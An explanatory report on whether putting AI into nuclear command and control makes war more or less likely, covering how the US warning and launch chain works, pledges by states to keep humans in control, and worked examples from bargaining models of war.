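# Would AI in nuclear command and control make war more or less likely?

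## What is nuclear command and control, and what would AI do in it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. All nine nuclear-armed states have some form of it, and the American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites estimates that the American system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that maintaining and modernising it would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

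Computers have helped run these systems since the 1950s. The newer development is machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It includes the large language models behind today's chatbots, which can summarise reports, answer questions and propose courses of action. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, describes the US, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems.

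AI in nuclear command and control could affect how often states choose to fight, how likely a war is to turn nuclear, and how likely a nuclear war is to start by mistake, through a false alarm, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. It could lower one of these risks while raising another. For example, software that weeds out false alarms would make a mistaken launch less likely, but a government that trusted its warning system more might take greater risks in a crisis.

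### What the system is for

States keep nuclear weapons chiefly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two kinds. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will probably fail, for example by building missile defences and hardened silos. Deterrence by punishment means convincing the attacker that the consequences will be unacceptable even if the attack succeeds, and the threat of nuclear retaliation is the standard case.

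A simple inequality shows where NC3 comes in. Suppose an attacker would gain G from a successful attack and puts its chance of success at p. It expects a loss L if the victim retaliates, and it puts the probability of retaliation at r. It has reason to hold back as long as

p × G < r × L.

Denial lowers p. The size and accuracy of the victim's arsenal largely determine L. NC3 affects r, because missile crews who never receive an order do not retaliate. For example, using invented numbers, if an attacker came to believe that destroying a few command posts and satellites would cut r from 0.9 to 0.1, its expected loss would fall to a ninth of what it was, even if all the victim's warheads remained intact.

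A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war. Planners usually imagine it as counterforce, which means it targets the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has absorbed such an attack. When each side has a secure second-strike capability, neither gains much by going first. This produces strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first. Stability weakens when a government fears that an attack would destroy its weapons or cut it off from them. It may then want to strike early, or to launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air.

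American planners summarize their requirements for NC3 as "always/never". *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, in any conditions, and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These demands are in tension because most checks that prevent a mistaken launch also slow down a genuine one. Advocates say AI could help with both by handling real attacks faster and rejecting false ones more reliably, but a given piece of software may help much more with one than the other.

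### A suspected launch, step by step

An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes. Detecting the launch, assessing it and transmitting orders take up much of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces cites analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes left to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Some analysts outside government therefore question whether the United States should keep the option of prompt launch.

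AI can be involved in this sequence to three degrees. In information processing, software turns raw signals into a description of what is happening, such as a missile track or a map of aircraft. In decision support, software sorts information for the people in charge, forecasts what an adversary will do or recommends a response, but a human decides. In automated launch, a system that has been switched on can order nuclear use without a further human decision. The line between information processing and decision support is blurry, because an alert that describes an object as "ballistic missile, 94 per cent confidence" also pushes its reader towards a conclusion.

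**Detection.** The earliest evidence of a launch is heat from the missile's exhaust, which satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Much of this step is already automatic. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and compute its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. Security planners have historically preferred such deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input and lets an engineer trace how it produced that output.

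Machine learning would improve information processing by distinguishing real launches from false alarms more precisely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with a library of known ones, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument, since technical faults have caused several past false alarms.

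**Assessment.** An alert has to be assessed to determine whether an attack is under way. In the United States, a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment collates the data and applies a rule known as dual phenomenology, which requires the assessment to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Officers then have to judge whether the combined data make sense, as a Soviet duty officer did in 1983 when satellites falsely indicated that American missiles had been launched.

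The North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US–Canadian body that watches for air and missile attack, already uses an AI tool named Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, according to Mishra and Reiner, the data was in separate systems and nobody saw all of it together. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon solicited software to combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should also produce alerts with confidence scores for workflows with an analyst in the loop, workflows with a human supervising, and automated workflows.

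The project concerns missile defence and threats in space, not nuclear orders. Automation is easier to defend in that role, because responding to a false alarm would waste an interceptor. But some American warning radars serve both missile defence and NC3, so the boundary between them is partly organisational. Faster fusion also doesn't settle whether a launch is a genuine threat. Agahi points out that software may be good at detecting a launch and still poor at making that judgement, because it depends on political and military context. Language models can read reports about that context, which older warning software could not, but it is unclear whether anyone should trust their interpretation of a situation with almost no precedents.

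**Conference.** If the assessment points to an attack or an anomaly, the president joins an emergency conference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub, and airborne command posts are the backup. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, provides the options.

Decision support fits naturally here. A language model could summarize incoming reports, lay out the options and estimate how the adversary would respond to each. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use such models to understand how conflicts could escalate, because nuclear strategy is largely about anticipating an adversary's response in extreme situations. Kimball fears instead that commanders under pressure would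 choose from machine-generated lists that leave out options a person would have thought of. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Some of AI's influence would come long before a crisis. Planning is one of the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3, and staff prepare and revise the plans in peacetime. If AI helped choose targets or draft options months earlier, the president could be considering its work even if no AI was in use during the crisis. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to a gathering of Nobel laureates, Kimball made the related point that speed may endanger human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

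**Decision.** The American president has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers can give their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. No nuclear-armed state publicly acknowledges having delegated this decision to a machine.

**Order.** STRATCOM's operations centre sends emergency action messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Hardened satellites carry these messages, and E-6B aircraft can relay orders to submarines if ground stations are destroyed. At this stage, AI would likely be used to predict which equipment will fail and to detect intruders on the network. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) names NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon's work on nuclear AI has continued. Automated launch would be a much bigger change, because a single machine process would handle assessment, decision and order.

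### What the United States, Russia and China have in use

Official American statements have become more explicit about AI in nuclear command and control. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, only new technologies for displaying and analysing data. By 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with the software subordinate to human authority. In March 2026 its new commander called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Fujimoto and Benz note that integrating NC3 is also one of the five lines of effort in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across all the armed services.

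None of this shows that a language model is used in the emergency conference. The commanders' statements are broad, and "integral to the mission" could describe logistics software. Scharre and Depp, who have followed the subject for years, write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This seems to contradict Kimball's account of a race, but the two may be compatible. Even if the Pentagon adopts AI first for intelligence and conventional operations, its output can still reach nuclear decisions, because the same intelligence and some of the same sensors feed both. The main concern in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is that AI in intelligence,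 cyber operations and targeting could affect how leaders interpret a warning or an adversary's intentions, even if nobody has decided to put AI into nuclear command.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Both have early-warning satellites and radars, and Russia inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order if an attack killed the leadership. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power have for some years described a Chinese move towards launching on warning. That posture would leave Beijing with as little time to decide as Washington and Moscow have, and so with the same reason to want faster assessment, but this motive is not evidence that China has a working system. The two governments have mainly issued statements of principle about AI and nuclear weapons. Claims that they are building AI into NC3 may well be right, but are less certain than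 the same claim about the United States, because US commanders have made that claim themselves.

### What the pledges of human control cover

Since 2022 most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ more than the common slogan "human in the loop" suggests.

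| Date | Document | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK defence AI strategy | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI the strategic systems use |
| August 2022 | US–UK–French working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
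| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for the same range of actions, where the president decides to begin or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Joint affirmation by presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | A policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential decision |
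| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and keep relevant weapons systems under their control |
| February 2026 | Indian statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | Russian report to the NPT review conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field |
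| May 2026 | US report to the same conference | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

Pakistan has said it supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The Association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

The Biden–Xi text is the only one here that the United States and China share, and it is among the narrowest. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a state could leave detection, assessment and drafting options to software and still honour it, as long as a person gave the order.

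The 2022 wording covers more, because "informing" a decision plainly includes warning and advice. But it constrains these uses little in practice, because it requires human involvement without limiting what the software may do or how far the human may rely on it. An officer who reads a machine-written assessment, finds nothing obviously wrong and passes it up the chain would arguably satisfy the text. The pledges also don't define which actions are "critical". The American report of May 2026 omits that phrase, and it is hard to tell whether the change widens the promise or only shortens the wording.

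The term "in the loop" causes trouble here partly because it comes from a different problem, human control over a weapon's targets. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop a weapon's action but need not approve it. That distinction works for a drone but does not easily fit a warning system, where the human approves a claim about what is happening and has only minutes to check it.

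More exact language also faces political resistance. In its 2024 comments to the United Nations on military AI, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has chosen to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, the type of document that contained the fullest US pledge in 2022.

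A government that keeps its pledge will not build a system that launches nuclear weapons on its own. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement to this a valuable first step. The pledges still allow most uses of AI in information processing and decision support, which are the uses that armed forces are pursuing.

### Proposals to make human control checkable

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that no dedicated framework governed AI in nuclear systems and proposed that states discuss the exact degree of human control they require, with clear red lines. Several proposals in 2026 addressed this gap. In his editorial, Kimball asks the major nuclear powers for a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers inside command systems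 that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and wants states to move away from prompt retaliation. That last measure doesn't involve software, but it could help as much as any of the others, because a leader with hours to decide has far less need to rely on a machine's assessment.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a state's nuclear and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress set a US precedent in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, which ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the attack-assessment system, with cyber risks among its concerns. The Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews could make, that systems behave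 largely as designed, that human judgement stays central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it. A reviewer would therefore have to trace where a model's output enters the chain, whether operators can still see the sensor data behind it, and how often they overrule it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard method for assessing the risk of AI in US NC3.

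A government can begin such a review without a treaty, but its rivals cannot verify the results. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet conclusive enough for experts, let alone adversaries, to agree on the result, and the software would be among a state's most closely guarded secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons (2025)*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, accepts this difficulty and recommends that states manage the risk by setting limits on themselves.

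Self-imposed limits and honest reviews can reduce the chance that a state's own system leads it into an accidental nuclear war. They do less for strategic stability, which also depends on what the other side believes. Chinese and Russian planners who cannot inspect American warning software have to guess how quickly it would lead to a launch, and American planners have to guess the same about Chinese and Russian software.

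## How does the cost of war affect the chance of war?

Whether a wrong guess about a rival's warning software leads to war depends on why states fight. According to the bargaining model of war, the mainstream theory in international relations, lower costs of war can raise the chance of fighting, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whose costs fall and how. A simpler, common view is that states fight when the costs seem low enough to make war worthwhile, so any technology that saves soldiers or money makes war more likely.

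The cost of war is everything a state expects to lose by fighting, including lives, money and political support, plus the risk of escalation. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the fighting eventually settled, because they would have kept what the war destroyed. Both sides know this before the war starts, so an explanation of the war has to show what stopped them from making a deal, not just that they disagreed or that one of them expected to gain by attacking.

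### The settlements that both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory that they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A a and B b, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

Let x be A's share in a peaceful settlement, so that B gets 1 − x. A prefers the settlement to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. Both prefer peace whenever

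p − a < x < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the sum of the two costs, so as long as war costs them anything, both sides always prefer some settlement to war. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100, each of whom can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average (half of $100, less $20), so both players do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

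The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize can be divided. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war. But states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and Fearon suspects that when they don't, the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the issue itself.

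The model measures costs relative to the stakes, so a and b halve if the prize doubles in value. A war that would kill few people still has a high cost if there is little to win. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that AI may change the stakes as well as the fighting, since Taiwan's chip industry could make the island more important to the United States. In the model, that would lower the American cost of a war over Taiwan even if the war were just as bloody.

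Lower costs of war narrow the bargaining range from both ends. If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and each side's cost falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the range shrinks from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.55. It still contains settlements that both sides prefer to war. If both know all the numbers and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, A demands p + b, where b is B's cost of war. That is the most B will concede, and B concedes it. In this case the chance of war is zero whether costs are high or low, but if b falls, A can't demand as much and B keeps more.

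### Why a state may not know what its rival will accept

A may not know b. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or costs and the other does not, and it can keep the state making demands from knowing where the bargaining range ends. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. Demanding more gets a state a better deal if its rival accepts, but makes a refusal more likely. The best demand usually carries some risk of war.

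A state with low costs of war gets better terms, so B has a reason to claim low costs whether or not it has them. A knows this, so it learns nothing when B says how much it is willing to suffer. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

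Strength can be as hard to communicate as resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing its plan for winning would have made the plan less likely to work.

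A government can show its determination more convincingly through actions than words. It can mobilise troops or stake its reputation in public, which a less determined government would hesitate to do. These signals work because they involve sacrifice or danger, but some of them raise the risk of the war they are meant to prevent.

Lindsay gives two reasons why military AI might make this problem worse. Many of its uses depend on secrecy and surprise, so a state cannot show a rival what it has without helping the rival counter it. And a state that fights with machines reveals little about its willingness to suffer, because its opponent cannot tell whether the state uses machines because they work best or because it fears casualties.

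### A worked example

A simple case shows how costs and private information interact. A makes a single demand, x, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A knows p and its own cost, a, but knows only that B's cost is between L and H, with every value equally likely.

B fights if its cost is less than x − p, the amount by which A's demand exceeds A's odds of winning. The chance of war is therefore (x − p − L) / (H − L) for demands within the uncertain region. A gets x if B accepts and p − a on average if B fights. If A weighs these outcomes by their probabilities and chooses the x with the highest average, its best demand is

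x = p + (H − a) / 2,

and the chance of war is

(H − a − 2L) / (2(H − L)).

If this expression is negative, A demands p + L, which even the version of B most ready to fight will accept, so the chance of war is zero.

Suppose p = 0.5, a = 0.2 and B's cost is between 0.1 and 0.5. A could demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it. Its best demand is 0.65, which B accepts with probability 87.5 per cent. Otherwise there is a war, which is worth 0.3 to A on average. A's expected result is 0.606, so it runs a one-in-eight risk of war to gain an extra 0.006 on average. A cautious leader might well refuse that gamble, and the exact percentages depend on the assumption that A cares only about its average result.

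The table shows what happens when costs change. The average width is A's cost plus the midpoint of B's.

| Change | A's cost | B's cost | A's demand | Average width of range | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| Halve A's cost only | 0.10 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Halve B's cost only | 0.20 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
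| Halve both | 0.10 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.575 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Take 0.05 off every cost | 0.15 | 0.05–0.45 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Add 0.05 to every cost | 0.25 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Same average cost for B, more uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.05–0.55 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 25% |

When only A's cost falls, a refusal hurts A less, so A asks for more and the chance of war doubles. When only B's cost halves, A settles for 0.55 and there is no war. B is readier to fight over any given demand, and A has less to gain by risking a higher one, because the gap between B's lowest and highest possible cost has also halved.

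That peaceful result requires A to know that B's cost has fallen. If A kept demanding 0.65, B would fight half the time. A secret drop in B's cost of fighting is therefore much more dangerous than a visible one, which strengthens Lindsay's point about secrecy.

Halving both sides' costs does not change the chance of war, because the gamble is the same on a smaller scale. Taking 0.05 off every cost, however, raises the chance to 25 per cent, because A's demand stays at 0.65 but more of the possible versions of B would rather fight than accept it. If only one side's costs fall by 0.05, the chance rises to 18.75 per cent, whichever side it is.

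The width of the bargaining range is a poor predictor of the chance of war. Halving both costs narrows the range the most but leaves the chance of war unchanged. In the last row, the average width stays the same but the chance of war doubles, solely because A knows less about B. A forecast about AI and war must therefore consider more than whether AI lowers the cost of fighting. Lindsay reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, calling the overall effect indeterminate because AI can alter power, costs, demands and uncertainty all at once. The example suggests that the effect is easier to determine once we know which state is making demands, how its costs change, and what its rival knows.

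Fearon proves a more general version of these results, in which B's cost can take any value from zero upwards and the probabilities can follow many different patterns. In that version, there is always some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough. In the version with a minimum cost L, however, A never gambles if H is no more than twice L, even if war would cost it nothing, because it is too sure of what B will concede. Low costs therefore create a risk of war in this version only if A is also uncertain enough.

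Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, use the same game to study whether trade prevents war. B's cost ranges from 0 to 1, so the chance of war is (1 − a) / 2. If war would also destroy trade worth t to A and u to B, and both know it, the chance falls to (1 − a − t − u) / 2, or to zero if that is negative. Gartzke and colleagues had argued in 2001 that such losses would make no difference, because A would see that B had more to lose and would demand more. Polachek and Xiang found that this argument wrongly ignored the trade A would lose.

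In a corrected version of an example from the earlier paper, two states dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A $20 and B anything from nothing to $40. The chance of war is 25 per cent, but it falls to zero if war would also cost each side $10 in trade. Most statistical studies find that states that trade more fight less, though that pattern alone cannot show that the fear of losing trade is the reason. The algebra in the example applies to any loss that both sides would suffer and both know about, including the risk of nuclear war.

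### Promises that a state will have reason to break

Some wars start even though neither side has private information. In a commitment problem, both sides would benefit from a settlement, but both can see that one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. The settlement fails because no world government can force states to keep their word.

Fearon compares one version to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability f if it attacks first and with a lower probability s if B does. A settlement then has to give each side at least as much as it could get by a surprise attack. The range of stable settlements runs from f − a to s + b, and its width is

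a + b − (f − s).

Here the sum of the costs matters directly. Suppose the costs a and b are 0.2 and 0.3, and striking first raises A's odds from 0.35 to 0.65. The stable range then runs from 0.45 to 0.65. If both costs halve, its lower end rises to 0.55 and its upper end falls to 0.5, so no settlement is stable. In the earlier example, halving both costs did not change the chance of war. A first strike that could destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons would make the advantage of striking first especially large, although a nuclear war would also have enormous costs.

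Technology can favour the attacker without creating this commitment problem. If it lowers the cost of attacking but makes success no more likely, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows, but Fearon finds no commitment problem. If it makes battles more decisive, total victory and total defeat both become more likely, which may make war less attractive to states that care most about survival. A claim that AI "favours the offence" could therefore mean three things with different consequences for peace.

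Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war on its own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about this advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that it makes other problems harder to solve by leaving less room for error.

Preventive war arises when power is shifting. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, because once it is stronger it will have reason to demand more. The declining state may decide to fight while its odds are still good. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about how a stronger Russia would behave in the Balkans, and no Russian promise about policy years ahead could have reassured them. Ceding territory can create the same problem. Finland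 refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

Powell argues that these cases share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. In his model, whether such a shift leads to war depends on its size compared with the cost of fighting. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found some experimental support for both parts of that comparison. In *Preventive Wars*, volunteers played a two-stage bargaining game in which the odds moved towards one side between the stages. There were fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. High fighting costs almost eliminated such wars after some of the rising side's opening offers. The players were not risking lives or a government, so the experiment is better evidence for the model's logic than for what states would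 do.

Powell also notes that a state must keep paying for the forces that deter an attack. If that spending exceeds the expected cost of a war that would remove the threat, the state may prefer to fight, even if it knows everything about its opponent. This becomes more likely if war costs less or if an arms race makes deterrence more expensive.

Technology that gives a state more accurate information about a rival's costs should help to prevent wars that start from private information. It does not make promises enforceable, so it does not address the other cause of war. In Powell's example, British leaders became more certain about Hitler's aims after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939. This made them readier to fight, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

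### Leaders who misjudge the costs, or escape them

Everything so far assumes that leaders estimate their odds and costs sensibly, but many officials are poor at this kind of judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials judged statements about military, political and economic affairs, such as whether NATO's members together spend more on defence than the rest of the world. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true a little under 60 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time.

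Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and some records of real work show less overconfidence. In an earlier study that the article cites, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Still, first impressions influence later analysis, and a crisis leaves little time to correct them. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, which suggests that training can fix part of the problem.

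The bargaining model can allow for disagreement about who would win. Suppose A believes it would win with probability m, while B puts A's chance at a lower figure, n. If a and b are the costs of war to A and B, as shares of the value of what is at stake, the two sides can settle only if m − n is less than a + b. In Fearon's $100 game, if each player is certain of winning, each values war at $80 after subtracting its $20 cost, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Higher combined costs therefore let the two sides disagree more and still settle. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, two governments can each overrate their own odds by 15 percentage points and still settle, because the resulting gap of 30 points is below the limit of 50. If both costs halve, the limit falls to 25 points and they can no longer settle.

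Leaders can also misjudge the costs of war. In the worked example, if war will cost A 0.2 but A believes it will cost 0.1, A makes the same demand as if its cost had really halved, and the chance of war is 25 per cent. A weapon that leaders wrongly believe will lower the cost of war therefore raises the chance of war as much as one that really does lower it. Changing the costs would make no difference if leaders ignored them altogether, but the evidence that leaders are overconfident falls well short of showing that they do.

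A separate objection is that the people who choose war may not be the ones who bear its costs. Fearon treats each state as a single actor, though he accepts that this leaves out something important in practice. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, account for this with a measure called political bias, which is the decision-maker's share of a war's gains divided by their share of its costs. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs the war as the country as a whole would. A ruler who keeps the spoils while conscripts die has a bias well above 1.

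Jackson and Morelli show that if both leaders are unbiased, and states can make payments and enforce peace treaties, some payment will always prevent war. With enough bias there may be no such payment, even when both sides have full information. Their inequalities show how this depends on the cost of war. Suppose two equally rich countries have even odds of winning, war costs each of them 10 per cent of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. If one country's leader is unbiased, the other's wants war when his bias is above 1.5, and the first country can buy him off as long as it is below 3. If war costs only 5 per cent, he wants it at a bias above 1.25, and nobody can buy him off above about 1.67. So when war costs less, less biased leaders can start wars that a payment could have prevented at the higher cost.

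There is direct evidence that politicians respond to costs they bear personally. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, during the twentieth-century wars fought with conscripts. Those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Although these votes were on the draft rather than on going to war, the comparison is unusually convincing because whether a legislator has a son or a daughter has little to do with ideology.

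If machines replace soldiers, a country's losses in war may fall greatly, but this matters little to a dictator who never cared about the soldiers. An elected leader who would lose office over casualties gains more freedom to fight. Nuclear war is different because a strike on the capital would threaten the leader too.

### Adding the risk of nuclear war

When a war could turn nuclear, each side's cost has two parts:

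cost of war = conventional loss + q × nuclear loss,

where q is the chance that the war turns nuclear. Nuclear loss is so large that a small q can dominate the sum. In the worked example, suppose a nuclear war would cost each side ten times what the prize is worth and q is 1 per cent. Then 0.1 of every cost comes from the nuclear risk. A's total of 0.2 is half conventional and half nuclear, and B's conventional loss is somewhere between 0 and 0.4.

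When both sides recognise a change in q, it raises or lowers every cost by the same amount. This kind of change had the strongest effect on the chance of war. The next table shows the effect in a single dispute, using the same invented numbers.

| q | A's total cost | Chance of war | Chance that the dispute ends in nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 25% | 0.125% |
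| 0.75% | 0.175 | 18.75% | 0.141% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 12.5% | 0.125% |
| 1.25% | 0.225 | 6.25% | 0.078% |
| 1.5% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A higher q deters some wars but makes each remaining war more dangerous. Until q reaches 0.75 per cent, the added danger outweighs the deterrence, so the chance of nuclear war rises. Above that, it falls. The chance of nuclear war is the same when q is 0.5 per cent as when it is 1 per cent, but there are twice as many wars at 0.5 per cent. This is one way to understand the stability–instability paradox, the claim that when all-out nuclear war is deterred, smaller wars become safer to start.

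Leaders decide whether to fight based on what they believe q is, but the true q determines how often a war turns nuclear. If both governments in the example believe that q is 1 per cent when it is really 3 per cent, they still fight 12.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of nuclear war is 0.375 per cent, three times what they believe. If a change in command software raised the true q and nobody noticed, nuclear war would become more likely because leaders would be no more reluctant to fight. The complete deterrence in the last row also depends on leaders calculating correctly and on no commitment problem driving them to fight.

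Nuclear war can also begin without anyone choosing a war. Over a year, the total risk is roughly

(chance of deliberate war × q) + chance of accidental nuclear war.

A deliberate war is one that a leader chooses to start. The value of q covers every way such a war could turn nuclear, including a decision to use the weapons and inadvertent escalation, meaning steps that nobody intended to lead to nuclear use. To avoid double counting, q includes any false alarm that triggers nuclear use during a deliberate war, and the last term covers only mistaken or unauthorised use at other times.

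Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of deliberate war between two nuclear powers is 2 per cent, q is 5 per cent and the chance of accidental nuclear war is 0.05 per cent. The total chance of nuclear war is then 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.15 per cent a year. If both sides get better warning software that halves the risk of an accident, but their greater confidence raises the chance of deliberate war to 3 per cent, the total becomes 0.15 + 0.025, or 0.175 per cent. Nuclear war is then more likely even though the software works as intended. If the chance of deliberate war rose only to 2.2 per cent, the total would fall to 0.135 per cent, though there would still be more conventional wars.

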